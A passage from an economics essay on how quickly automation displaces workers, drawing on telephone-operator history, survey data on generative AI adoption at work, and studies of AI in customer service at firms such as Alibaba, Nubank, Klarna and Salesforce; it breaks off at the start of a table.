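Women who marry and change their names are hard to trace from one census to the next, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow about 27,000 operators for ten years. They compared these women with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhoods.

Operators whose city converted to dial service were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone company operators ten years later, a drop of about a third from the usual rate. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. The women who kept working were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than the ones they would otherwise have had. A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities, published in 1933, found that 51 had work a year later, many after a spell of unemployment and at lower pay.

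The next cohort of young women did better. Conversion eliminated operator jobs equal to 0.66 percent of the cohort, but the share with any job barely changed. The margin of error was about 0.8 percentage points, so the data do not quite rule out that none of the lost jobs were replaced. More young women became secretaries or restaurant workers, and the youngest were the most likely to end up in lower-paid restaurant work. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before.

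The effect of conversion also depended on the local economy. Employment among young women fell after conversion in the cities where the Great Depression was most severe.

### Why AT&T took almost 60 years

Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented automatic switching in 1889, reportedly because the local operator was a competitor's wife and was redirecting his calls. AT&T tested such equipment in the early 1900s, but it was no cheaper or better than operators. According to Semafor, phone companies also thought dialing was too much work to ask of customers. AT&T's engineers recommended automatic switching for large cities in 1917.

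Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that the telephone operator's task was closely tied to the rest of the business. Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who had trouble. Telephone numbers began with the name of an exchange, which nobody could enter on a dial until AT&T put letters beside the digits. The company also had to supply new telephones and directories, hire mechanics, teach the public to dial and persuade regulators to approve new rates.

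Even after AT&T had solved these problems, small towns gained little from automation. A network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, so a city with 45,000 subscribers has about a billion and a town with 4,500 has about ten million. In the economists' model, the cost of using operators rises with the number of possible connections, so the town saves only about a hundredth as much as the city. By 1940, AT&T and other companies had at least partly automated service in 98 percent of the 50 largest cities but in only 7 percent of those outside the largest 500.

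AT&T was a regulated monopoly, which may have made it slower to change. The same change took from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia, under different systems of regulation. But a state monopoly ran the telephones in both countries, so these cases don't show how quickly competing companies would have acted. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that competition would have sped up the change, because each company would have had fewer customers over whom to spread the cost. Most employers of office workers do have competitors, so AT&T's 60 years is probably nearer the upper end of what to expect from AI.

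### Why the national decline was slower than the local one

Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924. Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not change over until March 1939. Because towns converted at different times, the total number of operators changed gradually. The table combines AT&T's figures with census counts of operators in the telephone industry.

| Year | AT&T telephones with dials | All operators | Young, white, American-born women among them |
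|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | none | 73,000 | 52,000 |
| 1920 | almost none | 135,000 | 92,000 |
| 1930 | 32% | 182,000 | 108,000 |
| 1940 | 60% | 153,000 | 42,000 |

A simple calculation reproduces the fall in the number of telephone operators in the 1930s. If converting a telephone to dial halves the number of operators it needs, the country needs 84 percent of the original number when 32 percent of telephones have dials and 70 percent when 60 percent do. That is a fall of about 17 percent over the decade, close to the 16 percent recorded in the census. The match is partly luck, since the Depression also affected how many people had telephones.

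Entry-level jobs disappeared much faster. The number of young women in the last column fell by 61 percent in the 1930s, while the number of other operators rose by almost half. This supports the view that hiring of young people falls first, although the Depression and longer schooling also kept some young women out of work.

Growing demand for calls then hid the effect of automation. About 350,000 women worked as phone company operators in 1950, according to Conversable Economist's *Telephone Operators* (2024), more than twice as many as in 1940. The two counts may use different definitions, but they suggest that an occupation may keep growing for decades after a machine can do most of its work.

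### Farm workers, bank tellers and secretaries

Farming's share of American jobs fell steadily between 1880 and 1980, by 20 to 25 percent per decade, according to Deming and colleagues. At that rate the share halves every 24 to 31 years, so it would have halved between about 1910, when tractors began to replace horses, and about 1940. The decline began long before tractors, partly because people buy only so much food and fewer farmers were needed to produce it as output per farmer rose. Most other jobs were in cities, so people often had to move to find new work.

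Bank tellers show why a machine may not reduce employment. American banks installed their first cash machines around 1970. James Bessen found that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004, but banks opened 43 percent more branches because each was cheaper to run. Together, those two changes would leave about 93 percent as many tellers. Tellers also spent more of their time selling other services. Their numbers fell substantially only after about 2010, as more customers did their banking online and by phone.

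Office work grew rapidly alongside early computers from 1940 to 1970, and it absorbed many of the women who might otherwise have become operators. Secretarial and billing work's share of jobs took about 40 years to halve after IBM released its personal computer. Office and administrative work's share fell 12 percent in the decade to 2012 and 22 percent in the decade to 2022. At the faster rate, the share would take another 28 years to halve.

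| Work | Machine in use from | What happened to the jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Young telephone operators in one city | The day of conversion | Fell by 50 to 80% almost at once |
| Young telephone operators nationally | 1919 | Fell by more than half by 1940 |
| All telephone operators nationally | 1919 | More numerous in 1950 than in 1920 |
| Farm workers | About 1910 | Share of all jobs halved by about 1940 |
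| Secretaries and billing staff | 1981 | Share of all jobs halved by the early 2020s |
| Bank tellers | About 1970 | Little change for several decades |

### How much the mix of occupations changed

Deming and colleagues used an index to measure change in the mix of occupations, and found that the mix changed least from 1990 to 2017. They divide jobs into about 20 groups and add up how much each group's share of employment changed over a decade, counting rises and falls alike. Sales, for example, fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of jobs between 2012 and 2022, which adds 1.7 points to the index.

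The most turbulent period was 1940 to 1970. Farming's share of jobs fell by more than 13 percentage points, and transport's share fell from 15 to 8 percent as cars replaced railroads. The last two decades of the nineteenth century, when farming's share fell by nearly 8 points, were also more disruptive than any decade of the computer age.

Such broad groups can hide the disappearance of a particular job. Telephone operators and secretaries both count as office and administrative workers, so replacing all the operators with secretaries would leave the index unchanged. AI could therefore eliminate an occupation quickly even in a decade when the index changes little.

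### How quickly new kinds of work appeared

David Autor and three co-authors, cited by Esposito and Zhang, estimate that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Among professionals the share was 74 percent. If employment moved into new titles at a steady rate over those 78 years, about 11 percent of the jobs still under old titles moved each decade.

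The actual rate varied by decade. Titles that the census added in the 1980s accounted for 3.8 percent of work in 1990, and titles from the 1990s accounted for 11.4 percent in 2000. Another economist, Jeffrey Lin, used a different list of titles and put the second figure at 4.4 percent. Many new titles are also specialized versions of old ones. "Medical stenographer," for example, was a new title for a stenographer who took notes for a doctor. The 60 percent figure therefore overstates how much work is entirely new.

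Evidence from the early computer age gives some support to Esposito and Zhang's model, in which losses come before new jobs. The two economists compared industries by how many automation patents affected their occupations. By 1982, firms founded before 1977 had lost more jobs in the more exposed industries. The additional loss for each standard deviation of exposure was about 5% of the industry's total 1978 employment. The corresponding gain at newer firms was less than 1%, which is within the margin of error. By 1998 the estimated gain at newer firms was about 6%, but it was too imprecise to show that they had made up the loss.

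### Whether AI would spread out the losses

AI is software, so it doesn't require rewiring exchanges one city at a time and is unlikely to spread from city to city over 60 years. However, rewiring only partly explains AT&T's staggered schedule. Its regional companies could all buy the same equipment from the same manufacturer, but their managers decided separately when to install it. Employers will also decide separately when to adopt AI, so one insurer might reorganize all its offices in a month while a competitor waits five years.

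Online shopping is a useful precedent because a website can take orders from almost every town as soon as it opens. But online sales grew only from 7 percent of American retail sales in 2015 to 15.6 percent by 2024. Retailers needed warehouses and delivery vans. AI doesn't need these to do office work, so it could spread faster. However, the 2024 European survey described earlier found that the use of generative AI varied widely between countries, even though much the same chatbots were available across the continent.

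The type of task probably matters more than location. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that some automation, such as software that detects fraudulent payments, fits into existing work and can spread quickly. Other machines require changes throughout an organization. When the US tax agency began processing returns by computer in the 1960s, it also had to introduce taxpayer identification numbers and move work from branches to central offices. Even a machine that does only one task can require this much change if many other tasks depend on that task, as AT&T found.

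Annual job losses depend heavily on how fast employers convert. Suppose AI halves the number of jobs in an occupation at each employer that reorganizes around it. If employers converted at the rate telephones switched to dial in the 1930s, 2.8 percent a year, the occupation would lose 1.4 percent of its original jobs annually. If the share of converted employers rose from 10 to 90 percent in ten years, the loss would average 4 percent a year. If that took five years, it would average 8 percent. Even 8 percent is below normal staff turnover in most industries, so attrition could cover much of the cut.

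Job losses would also be harder on workers if they happened everywhere at once. After Lawrence converted, an operator could still look for the same work in Lowell, and older operators whose cities converted were more likely to move away. If employers everywhere gave the same job to AI within a few years, moving would help much less. The results from the Depression suggest that young people would also struggle to find other work if those cuts came during a recession.

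## Whether generative AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies

Generative AI has spread among American workers three to four times as fast as computers did, and about as fast as the internet. Most workers who use it still do so for a small part of their job. Economists measure this adoption, but nobody directly measures how quickly employers are reorganizing work around AI, which comes later.

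### Workers who use AI

In 1984 the US Census Bureau began asking employed people whether they used a computer for their job. Since the summer of 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked the same question about generative AI in a quarterly survey of a national sample of adults aged 18 to 64. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* reports that the share of employed adults using it for work fell from 33 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 31 percent in the fourth, then rose every quarter to reach 45 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

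Esposito and Zhang compare these figures with older government data. Computer use at work rose from 25 percent in 1984 to 46 percent in 1993, and internet use at work rose from 16 percent in 1997 to 42 percent in 2001. Whether AI is spreading faster depends on when one starts counting.

| Technology | Starting point | Share of workers using it | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | First popular home computers, 1977 | 46% in 1993 | 16 |
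| Computers | IBM PC, 1981 | 46% in 1993 | 12 |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | 42% in 2001 | 6 |
| Generative AI | GPT-2, February 2019 | 45% in spring 2026 | 7 |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 45% in spring 2026 | 3.5 |

Esposito and Zhang count from GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, and by that measure generative AI has spread about as fast as the internet did. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, count from the first mass-market product, and by that measure it has spread faster. They chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT.

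The later start date for AI is probably fairer. GPT-2 was of little use to anyone who couldn't write code, and an equivalent starting point for the internet would be in the 1980s, when universities were already exchanging email.

Small changes in the estimates can also change the conclusion. In their February 2025 draft, Bick and colleagues concluded that AI had spread at work as fast as the personal computer, with 27 percent of workers using AI two years after ChatGPT's release, compared with 25 percent using PCs three years after the IBM PC's release. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gives higher figures for late 2024 and concludes that AI spread faster.

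A comparison of how steeply use rose needs no start date. If use went from a share y₁ to a share y₂ over t years, the steepness of a logistic curve through both points is

b = [ln(y₂/(1 − y₂)) − ln(y₁/(1 − y₁))] / t

and the 10-to-90 time is 4.4/b. For AI, use rose from 31 to 45 percent in a year and a half, so b is about 0.4 and the 10-to-90 time about 11 years. The table assumes that every worker eventually uses the technology.

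| Use at work | Period | Change | Implied 10-to-90 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 1984 to 1993 | 25% to 46% | 42 years |
| Internet | 1997 to 2001 | 16% to 42% | 13 years |
| Generative AI | Late 2024 to spring 2026 | 31% to 45% | 11 years |

AI's lead over the internet is too small to mean much. Starting the estimate one quarter earlier, when the share was 33 percent, raises AI's 10-to-90 time to 15 years. The internet's time is also doubtful, because a change in the survey may explain part of the jump in the recorded share from 26 to 42 percent between 2000 and 2001. AI's lead over computers is much more secure. If only 60 percent of workers ever use each technology, the 10-to-90 time falls to about 26 years for computers and 6 for AI, so AI still spreads about four times as fast.

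A steep curve can flatten early. Internet use at work was still 42 percent in 2003, two years after it had reached that level.

### Why newer technologies arrive sooner

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a technology reached a country 45 years after it was invented, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies. For ChatGPT, the lag was close to zero in most of the world, because people could use it on the day it launched.

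A technology that arrives early is not always used heavily. Comin and another economist, Martí Mestieri, later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies but falling behind in how intensively they used them.

It is also unclear whether the lags are still shrinking. By Esposito and Zhang's dates, electricity took fourteen years to go from breakthrough to first usable product. Computing and AI each took about six years, then about four more to reach a mass market.

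Price probably explains much of why generative AI has spread so fast. In the 1980s employers and households had to buy computers, whereas ChatGPT has a free version that runs on machines people already own. Bick and colleagues found that 34 percent of adults used generative AI outside work in 2024, compared with 5 percent who used a computer at home in 1984. They caution that equal adoption does not imply equal benefit. A worker needs much less reason to try a free chatbot than a company needed to buy a computer, so 45 percent of workers using AI probably means a smaller change in how people work than 46 percent using computers did.

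### Firms that use AI

The Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. In September 2023 it began asking whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services," and the share saying yes rose from 3.7 percent to 10 percent by October 2025. In November 2025 it began asking about AI use in any business function, and the share saying yes rose from 17 percent to 24 percent by October 2026. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts that share between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, so at least four of the seven points of growth came after May.

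The old and new figures come from different questions and do not form one series. A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Plotting the figures as one line would show adoption jumping by 7 points in a month, more than it had risen in the previous two years.

Multiplying all the old figures by 1.7 would not convert them accurately, because the effect of the new wording varied by industry. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), shows that the new wording raised reported use by 47 percent in professional services and by 159 percent in manufacturing. Manufacturers had apparently been using AI mostly in their offices.

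In the new series, the rise from 17 to 24 percent in eleven months implies that adoption would take about nine years to go from 10 to 90 percent if all firms eventually use AI. Eleven months is a short period to extrapolate from, and many small businesses may never have a use for AI.

Allen also compares three surveys from late 2025 that seem to contradict each other. About 18 percent of firms used AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their job, and 78 percent of the labor force worked at a firm that had adopted AI. The figures differ partly because firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of all firms but employ only 27 percent of workers. For example, if 99 firms have ten employees each, one has 1,200, and only the large firm uses AI, then 1 percent of firms use AI but 55 percent of workers have an employer that does.

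Allen thinks differences in firm size account for much of the gap, but they cannot account for most of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights firms by their number of employees and gets 32 percent, still far below the 78 percent from a survey of executives, who may count smaller uses of AI or feel pressure to report using it.

Surveys of workers disagree as well. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that 52 percent of workers in a Gallup poll used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, 7 points above Bick and colleagues' figure. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in a Federal Reserve survey from October 2025, only one in four workers used generative AI on the job. The trend within a single survey is therefore more reliable than any survey's estimate of how many workers use AI.

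### How much of the work involves AI

Most people who use AI at work do not use it every day. In November 2025, 41 percent of workers used it and 12 percent used it daily. Daily use had grown by 32 percent over the year and overall use by 31 percent, so the share of users who used it daily had barely changed. Gallup put daily use at 15 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones they regularly used AI for. Adoption was above 20 percent in four out of five occupations but above 70 percent in only one out of six. Among tasks, adoption was highest, at 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information.

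In many occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI and more than half do not. Clerical workers use it less than their exposure scores would suggest. Among receptionists and information clerks, 8 percent used it, compared with 81 percent of computer programmers. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may have weaker technical skills and face stricter rules about private data. If so, these barriers may be slowing change in some of the jobs that AI could most easily take over.

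People may use AI more as they gain experience with it. Those who had used it for longer used it for more of their tasks, which suggests that they learn on one task and then try others.

Work hours involving AI have grown mainly because more people use it. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that the share of work hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The share of workers using it each week also rose, from 28 to 39 percent, so weekly users used AI in about 15 percent of their work hours at the start and 16 percent at the end. The post concludes that existing users were relying on AI more heavily, but that increase is small, and Bick and colleagues find that the average user's weekly hours with AI at work have been flat since late 2024.

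Workers save less time with generative AI than they spend using it. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that AI saved 1.4 percent of all American work hours at the end of 2024 and 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. If employers could cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, 2.2 percent would be about 3.5 million of the country's 159 million payroll jobs. That would be hard, because each user saves an average of about two hours a week.

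The estimate depends on workers judging how much time AI saves them, which the programmers in METR's first trial got badly wrong. The longest saving a respondent can choose is "more than 4 additional hours" a week, so workers who save five hours and workers who save twenty give the same answer. The question can therefore be used to measure the spread of small savings, but not the replacement of half a job.

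### What company accounts show

Records from business accounts suggest much faster growth than the surveys do. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) tracks ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organizations, by counting output tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces. The total rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among organizations that had already signed up by June 2025.

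Token counts measure the volume of text, not the amount of work done. A newer model that gives longer answers produces more tokens even if users ask the same questions. Use also accelerated among old and new customers at the same time in early 2026. If the growth had come mainly from each company gradually learning to use the product, newer customers should have accelerated later than older ones. A change in the product, such as a better model, would explain the timing more easily.

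The customers are also unusually large. Among American public companies, the median customer had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the median non-customer. Chatterji and colleagues are OpenAI employees or paid contractors, and OpenAI benefits from evidence that companies increasingly use its products. Still, these are records of actual use, so they don't depend on people remembering how often they used AI.

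Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same company. That could mean AI is helping junior staff learn faster, or that junior staff do the kind of work AI can take over.

### Where the saved time goes

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), by two economists at the Bank of Korea, reports on a survey of 5,512 Korean workers from May and June 2025. About 52 percent had used generative AI for work, well above the American share at the time. People who had used it in the previous week spent 3.8 percent less time working. Across all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4 percent.

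Suh and Oh then asked workers how much they produced now, if their output before AI was 100. They found almost no relationship between time saved and extra output (a correlation of 0.008). About half of users had saved almost no time. More than a third said they produced less than before, and two in five of those said they weren't yet used to the tools.

Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the time they saved as slack, meaning paid time at work when they weren't working. This is plausible for salaried staff with a fixed amount to do, who gain nothing by telling their manager they finished early. But slack rose by only 1.3 percentage points of users' time at work, which looks like less than half of the time saved. The rest may have gone to other tasks, as most of the saved time did in the Danish study of chatbot users.

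Employers could still use this spare time to cut jobs later by leaving vacancies unfilled. That would be hard, because about 70 percent of the average user's time saving came from a single task, so each person has a little spare time in one part of the job.

### AI revenue compared with wages

Customer spending is another measure of how deeply AI has been adopted. OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. That is about 0.15 percent of the roughly $13 trillion that American employers pay each year in wages and salaries, and part of the revenue came from consumers and from customers in other countries.

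AI sales have grown quickly, so suppose that American employers now spend $100 billion a year on AI, about 0.8 percent of the wage bill. How much work this represents depends on how cheap AI is. If R is what employers spend, W is the wage bill and c is AI's cost as a share of the wages for the same work, AI does

R / (c × W)

of all paid work. If AI costs as much as the person, c is 1 and the share is 0.8 percent. If it costs a quarter as much, the share is 3.1 percent, and if it costs a tenth as much, 7.7 percent. Low revenue therefore does not prove that AI does little work. It may only mean that AI is cheap.

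Workers' reports allow a rough check. If AI saves 2.2 percent of hours, that time is worth about $280 billion a year in wages, so employers spending $100 billion would be paying about 35 cents for each dollar of time saved. At that price, AI would be a good investment even though its effect on the total amount of paid work would be small. But some of the spending goes to experiments that save no time, and some of the saved time is slack, so employers pay wages for idle hours as well as paying for the AI.

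### Signs that use has become deep

The number of business functions in which firms use AI is more informative than the share of workers who use it, because that share could rise from 45 to 60 percent without any employer reorganizing. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57 percent of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Only 2 percent of firms cut jobs because of AI, but cuts are more common among firms that use it in more functions or spend more on integrating it into their operations. After accounting for those differences, the paper finds that firms whose workers use AI for more tasks are no more likely to cut jobs. These are only correlations from a single round of questions between November 2025 and January 2026. If the Census Bureau repeated the questions, a rapid rise in the number of functions would be a better warning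 of displacement than a rise in the number of users.

Hours of use will become a worse measure if agents take over whole assignments. Someone who spends ten minutes giving an agent a day's work would be recorded as using AI for ten minutes. Spending on AI per employee would reflect the agent's work, though falling prices would hide some of it. If that spending rose quickly while hours of use stayed flat, AI would probably be doing more work on its own.

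## What happened when AI entered customer service

If AI displaces office workers quickly, customer service should be among the first areas affected. Much of the work is written, and the same questions keep coming up. Companies store past conversations, which developers can use to train a model, and they measure how quickly and how well each worker resolves problems. By one industry estimate, 60 percent of contact center workers leave each year, so employers could cut these jobs without layoffs.

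Brookings rated 86 percent of customer service tasks as having high automation potential (Rogelberg, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that customer support would be "totally gone" (quoted in Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*).

### An assistant that suggested replies

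*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 people who provided chat support for a large American software company. Most of them worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small businesses in the United States. In late 2020 the company began giving them an assistant built on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model released more than two years before ChatGPT. The assistant read each conversation and suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the worker could use, edit or ignore.

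Only two people trained the staff, and the company had a limited budget for the tool, so access spread gradually. On the average team, the share of workers with the assistant rose from 5 percent in October 2020 to 70 percent in January 2021. The economists could compare workers who had just received it with colleagues who were still waiting.

Workers with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour, about 2.3 instead of 2.0. They finished each chat nearly four minutes sooner and handled more chats at once. On average, customer satisfaction and the share of problems they solved barely changed.

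With the AI assistant, the least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36 percent more issues per hour, while the most skilled fifth gained almost nothing and did slightly worse on quality. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the best workers may have accepted adequate suggestions instead of writing better replies themselves. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't.

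Managers chose who got the AI assistant first, and if they favored their best staff, the comparison would overstate the assistant's effect. To check for this, the economists used the date each worker's team first got access instead of the worker's own date, and found gains at least as large.

The quit rate among workers with less than six months' experience also fell by about 10 percentage points, from 25 percent. This result is less certain, because the company may have given the assistant to people it expected to stay.

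Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12 percent fewer working hours. At 60 percent turnover, a contact center that stopped hiring would shrink by that much in about seven weeks. The economists had no data on hiring or wages, so they could not tell whether the company shrank this way.

### How the assistant passed on skilled workers' habits

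The company that built the assistant trained it on past conversations, labeled with whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took. Conversations by top performers counted for more. The assistant could therefore learn habits that nobody had written down. For example, the best workers asked more questions before offering a solution, which kept them from spending time on the wrong problem. The assistant could then suggest such a question to a new worker during a chat.

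Weaker workers began to write more like the strongest ones. The similarity between the two groups' writing rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means that two texts have the same meaning. Changes in the questions customers asked may explain part of the increase.

The software failures provide better evidence that workers learned from the assistant. When it stopped working, workers who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than before they had it. The improvement was larger the longer they had used the tool, and appeared only among those who had followed its suggestions closely. Such failures were rare, so the estimates are imprecise.

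An AI assistant probably affects beginners differently from a system that answers customers on its own. The assistant makes beginners more productive, and the newest workers gained the most in these results. But an autonomous system takes the simple questions that beginners usually start with, so hiring of young people could still fall first.

### Systems that answer customers alone

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba, with an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions to human staff. Chats became shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but just as many customers came back with the same problem within three days. With the assistant, the best workers got lower ratings and more repeat contacts, partly because they spent longer away from each chat.

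In May 2024, Alibaba developed a system that talks to customers itself while a person supervises. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 workers that August. Some supervised the system and handled their remaining chats as usual, while the others answered all their chats themselves.

Alibaba considered only 5.8 percent of the chats standard enough for the system. Of the chats it handled, the system finished 35 percent without a person taking over. By these figures, AI resolved about 2 percent of all chats alone. An older, rule-based chatbot had already filtered out the easiest questions, so the total share of customer service handled by machines was higher.

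| How the AI's chat ended | Share of AI chats | Length compared with human chats | Customer rating, on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | 65% shorter | 0.86 lower |
| Problem was beyond the AI | 44% | 19% longer | about the same |
| Customer became frustrated | 9% | 41% longer | 0.93 lower |
| Supervisor chose to step in | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower |

When the AI finished alone, customers were no more likely to return with the same problem, so they probably disliked how it communicated rather than its solutions. When a human took over after a customer became frustrated, the human often made less effort, sending fewer messages and replying more slowly. Zhang and Narayandas also found that AI suggestions worked poorly after earlier service failures. Their year-long experiment covered 138 workers and more than 250,000 conversations, according to *The Fast-Talking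 AI Chat Agent* from the Harvard Business School AI Institute.

Alibaba's AI system made customer service chats 3.2 percent shorter overall. The company paid workers for each standard chat whether they or the AI handled it, so the experiment probably saved little in wages. Alibaba still extended the system to all its support workers on September 1, 2024.

The Brazilian bank Nubank, which has more than 100 million customers, has since put five AI agents to work on different subjects. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares each agent with the automated service it replaced. The table shows the change in the share of cases closed without a person, and the difference between customers' satisfaction with the AI and with human experts.

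| Subject | Change in cases closed without a person | Satisfaction compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +29 points | −10 points |
| Credit limits | +7.5 points | −7.1 points |
| Card management | +4.8 points | −1.1 points |
| Debt management | +2.9 points | −23.6 points |
| Product questions | −1.5 points | −6.2 points |

The large gain in card delivery took a lot of preparation. The earliest version could only look up help articles or transfer the customer. Nubank's engineers then turned the bank's written procedures into steps for the AI, connected it to delivery records and let it order a replacement card. They tested ten versions, starting each with 1 percent of customers. A company has to repeat much of this complementary investment for each subject customers ask about.

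In the other four subjects, the new agents left human staff with nearly as many cases as before, even though customers liked them better than the old service. The comparison with human experts is probably biased in the AI's favor, because human staff get the cases it can't handle. The researchers also work for Nubank. But they used models from 2025, and Alibaba's experiment is more than two years old, so current systems can probably resolve a larger share of cases.

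### What Klarna and Salesforce reported

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff and handling two thirds of its customer service chats (Fortune, 2024). The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Divided among 700 workers, that is about 3,300 a month each, or roughly 20 an hour.

The claim of doing "the work of 700 people" is plausible for short chats. Alibaba's workers handled about three chats at once, each lasting nearly eight minutes, or about 24 an hour. Workers at the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied handled between two and three an hour. The figure of 700 therefore depends on which workers the company used for comparison, and it isn't a count of jobs lost.

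In mid-2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that people would provide a premium service while AI answered the easy questions. The company began recruiting staff who could log in when needed, including some of its own customers. Human hiring and automation grew together, though news reports often treated the change as a retreat from AI. *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, published by Sacra, reports that by early 2026 Klarna estimated its assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time staff. The assistant was handling two thirds of chats within a month, but its estimated work rose by only about a fifth over the next two years.

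Klarna also reported that its headcount at the end of 2025 was 49 percent lower than three years earlier, while revenue had grown by 104 percent. The decline averages about 20 percent a year, which a company can achieve by not replacing people who leave. It covers the whole company and began more than a year before Klarna announced what the assistant could do. Klarna buys much of its customer service from outside agencies, so many of the people the assistant replaced were never in its headcount. The 49 percent decline and the 850 people's worth of work therefore mostly involve different workers.

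In September 2025 Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said that he had cut customer support from about 9,000 people to 5,000 because "I need less heads," as Rogelberg quotes him. This 44 percent drop is the largest that a big company has attributed to AI in customer service. The company said that it had stopped refilling some support jobs and moved hundreds of people to other departments, so fewer than 4,000 people lost their jobs, although the work of about 4,000 was displaced.

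Benioff gave these numbers in an interview, not in audited accounts, and Salesforce sells the AI agents he credited. Klarna was preparing to go public when it promoted its assistant. The numbers may be accurate despite these incentives, but audited counts of support staff, including those at outside agencies, would be much stronger evidence.

Other companies report time saved instead of jobs cut. A customer service adviser at the cosmetics company L'Oréal used to need ten minutes and about 15 screens to issue a discount code, and now types a request to an AI tool. The company's tools cut the time to handle a case by 64 percent, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). If advisers spent all their time on cases, each could handle 2.8 times as many as before. Whether L'Oréal needs fewer advisers depends on how many cases arrive and how much of the day advisers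 spend on them.

### Outsourced jobs in the Philippines

The Philippines is a good place to look for job losses because foreign companies send so much customer service work there. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's contact centers added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and employed 1.68 million. The wider outsourcing industry, which also covers technical support and back-office work, employed about 1.9 million.

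Job growth has slowed, however. Employment in the industry nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, growing about 7 percent a year, but it grew only 3.7 percent in 2025. Ammachchi (2026) notes in *The Philippine Paradox* that revenue is still rising while job growth slows, as one would expect if each worker produced more. The industry association has cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. Reaching the old target would have required growth of 9.6 percent a year, so part of the cut corrects an unrealistic plan.

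Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, argues that AI makes customer service cheaper and that companies respond by buying more of it. He notes that unemployment in the Philippines fell from 9 percent in 2021 to about 5 percent in July 2026, and in India from about 7 to 6 percent. These figures are weak evidence. Outsourcing employs only about 4 percent of Filipino workers, so losing even a tenth of those jobs would raise unemployment by less than half a percentage point. The economy was also still recovering from the pandemic in 2021.

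The growth in contact centers could also come from jobs that moved from richer countries. The assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied improved the English of workers in the Philippines more than that of U.S. workers. AI may therefore have made it easier to send work abroad, which could add jobs in Manila while cutting them in Ohio.

### Jobs in the United States

The United States had about 2.8 million customer service representatives in 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects that number to fall by about 5 percent by 2034, a much slower decline than Salesforce reported in its own department. The bureau still expects about 340,000 openings a year, nearly all to replace people who leave.

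Young people seem to be losing ground sooner. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) lists customer service among the fields exposed to AI. In those fields, employment of people aged 22 to 25 is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, and the paper finds no comparable gap among older workers. American employment figures do not show whether a support job went to AI or to another country.

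### How long it took

| Event | Date | Years after ChatGPT's release |
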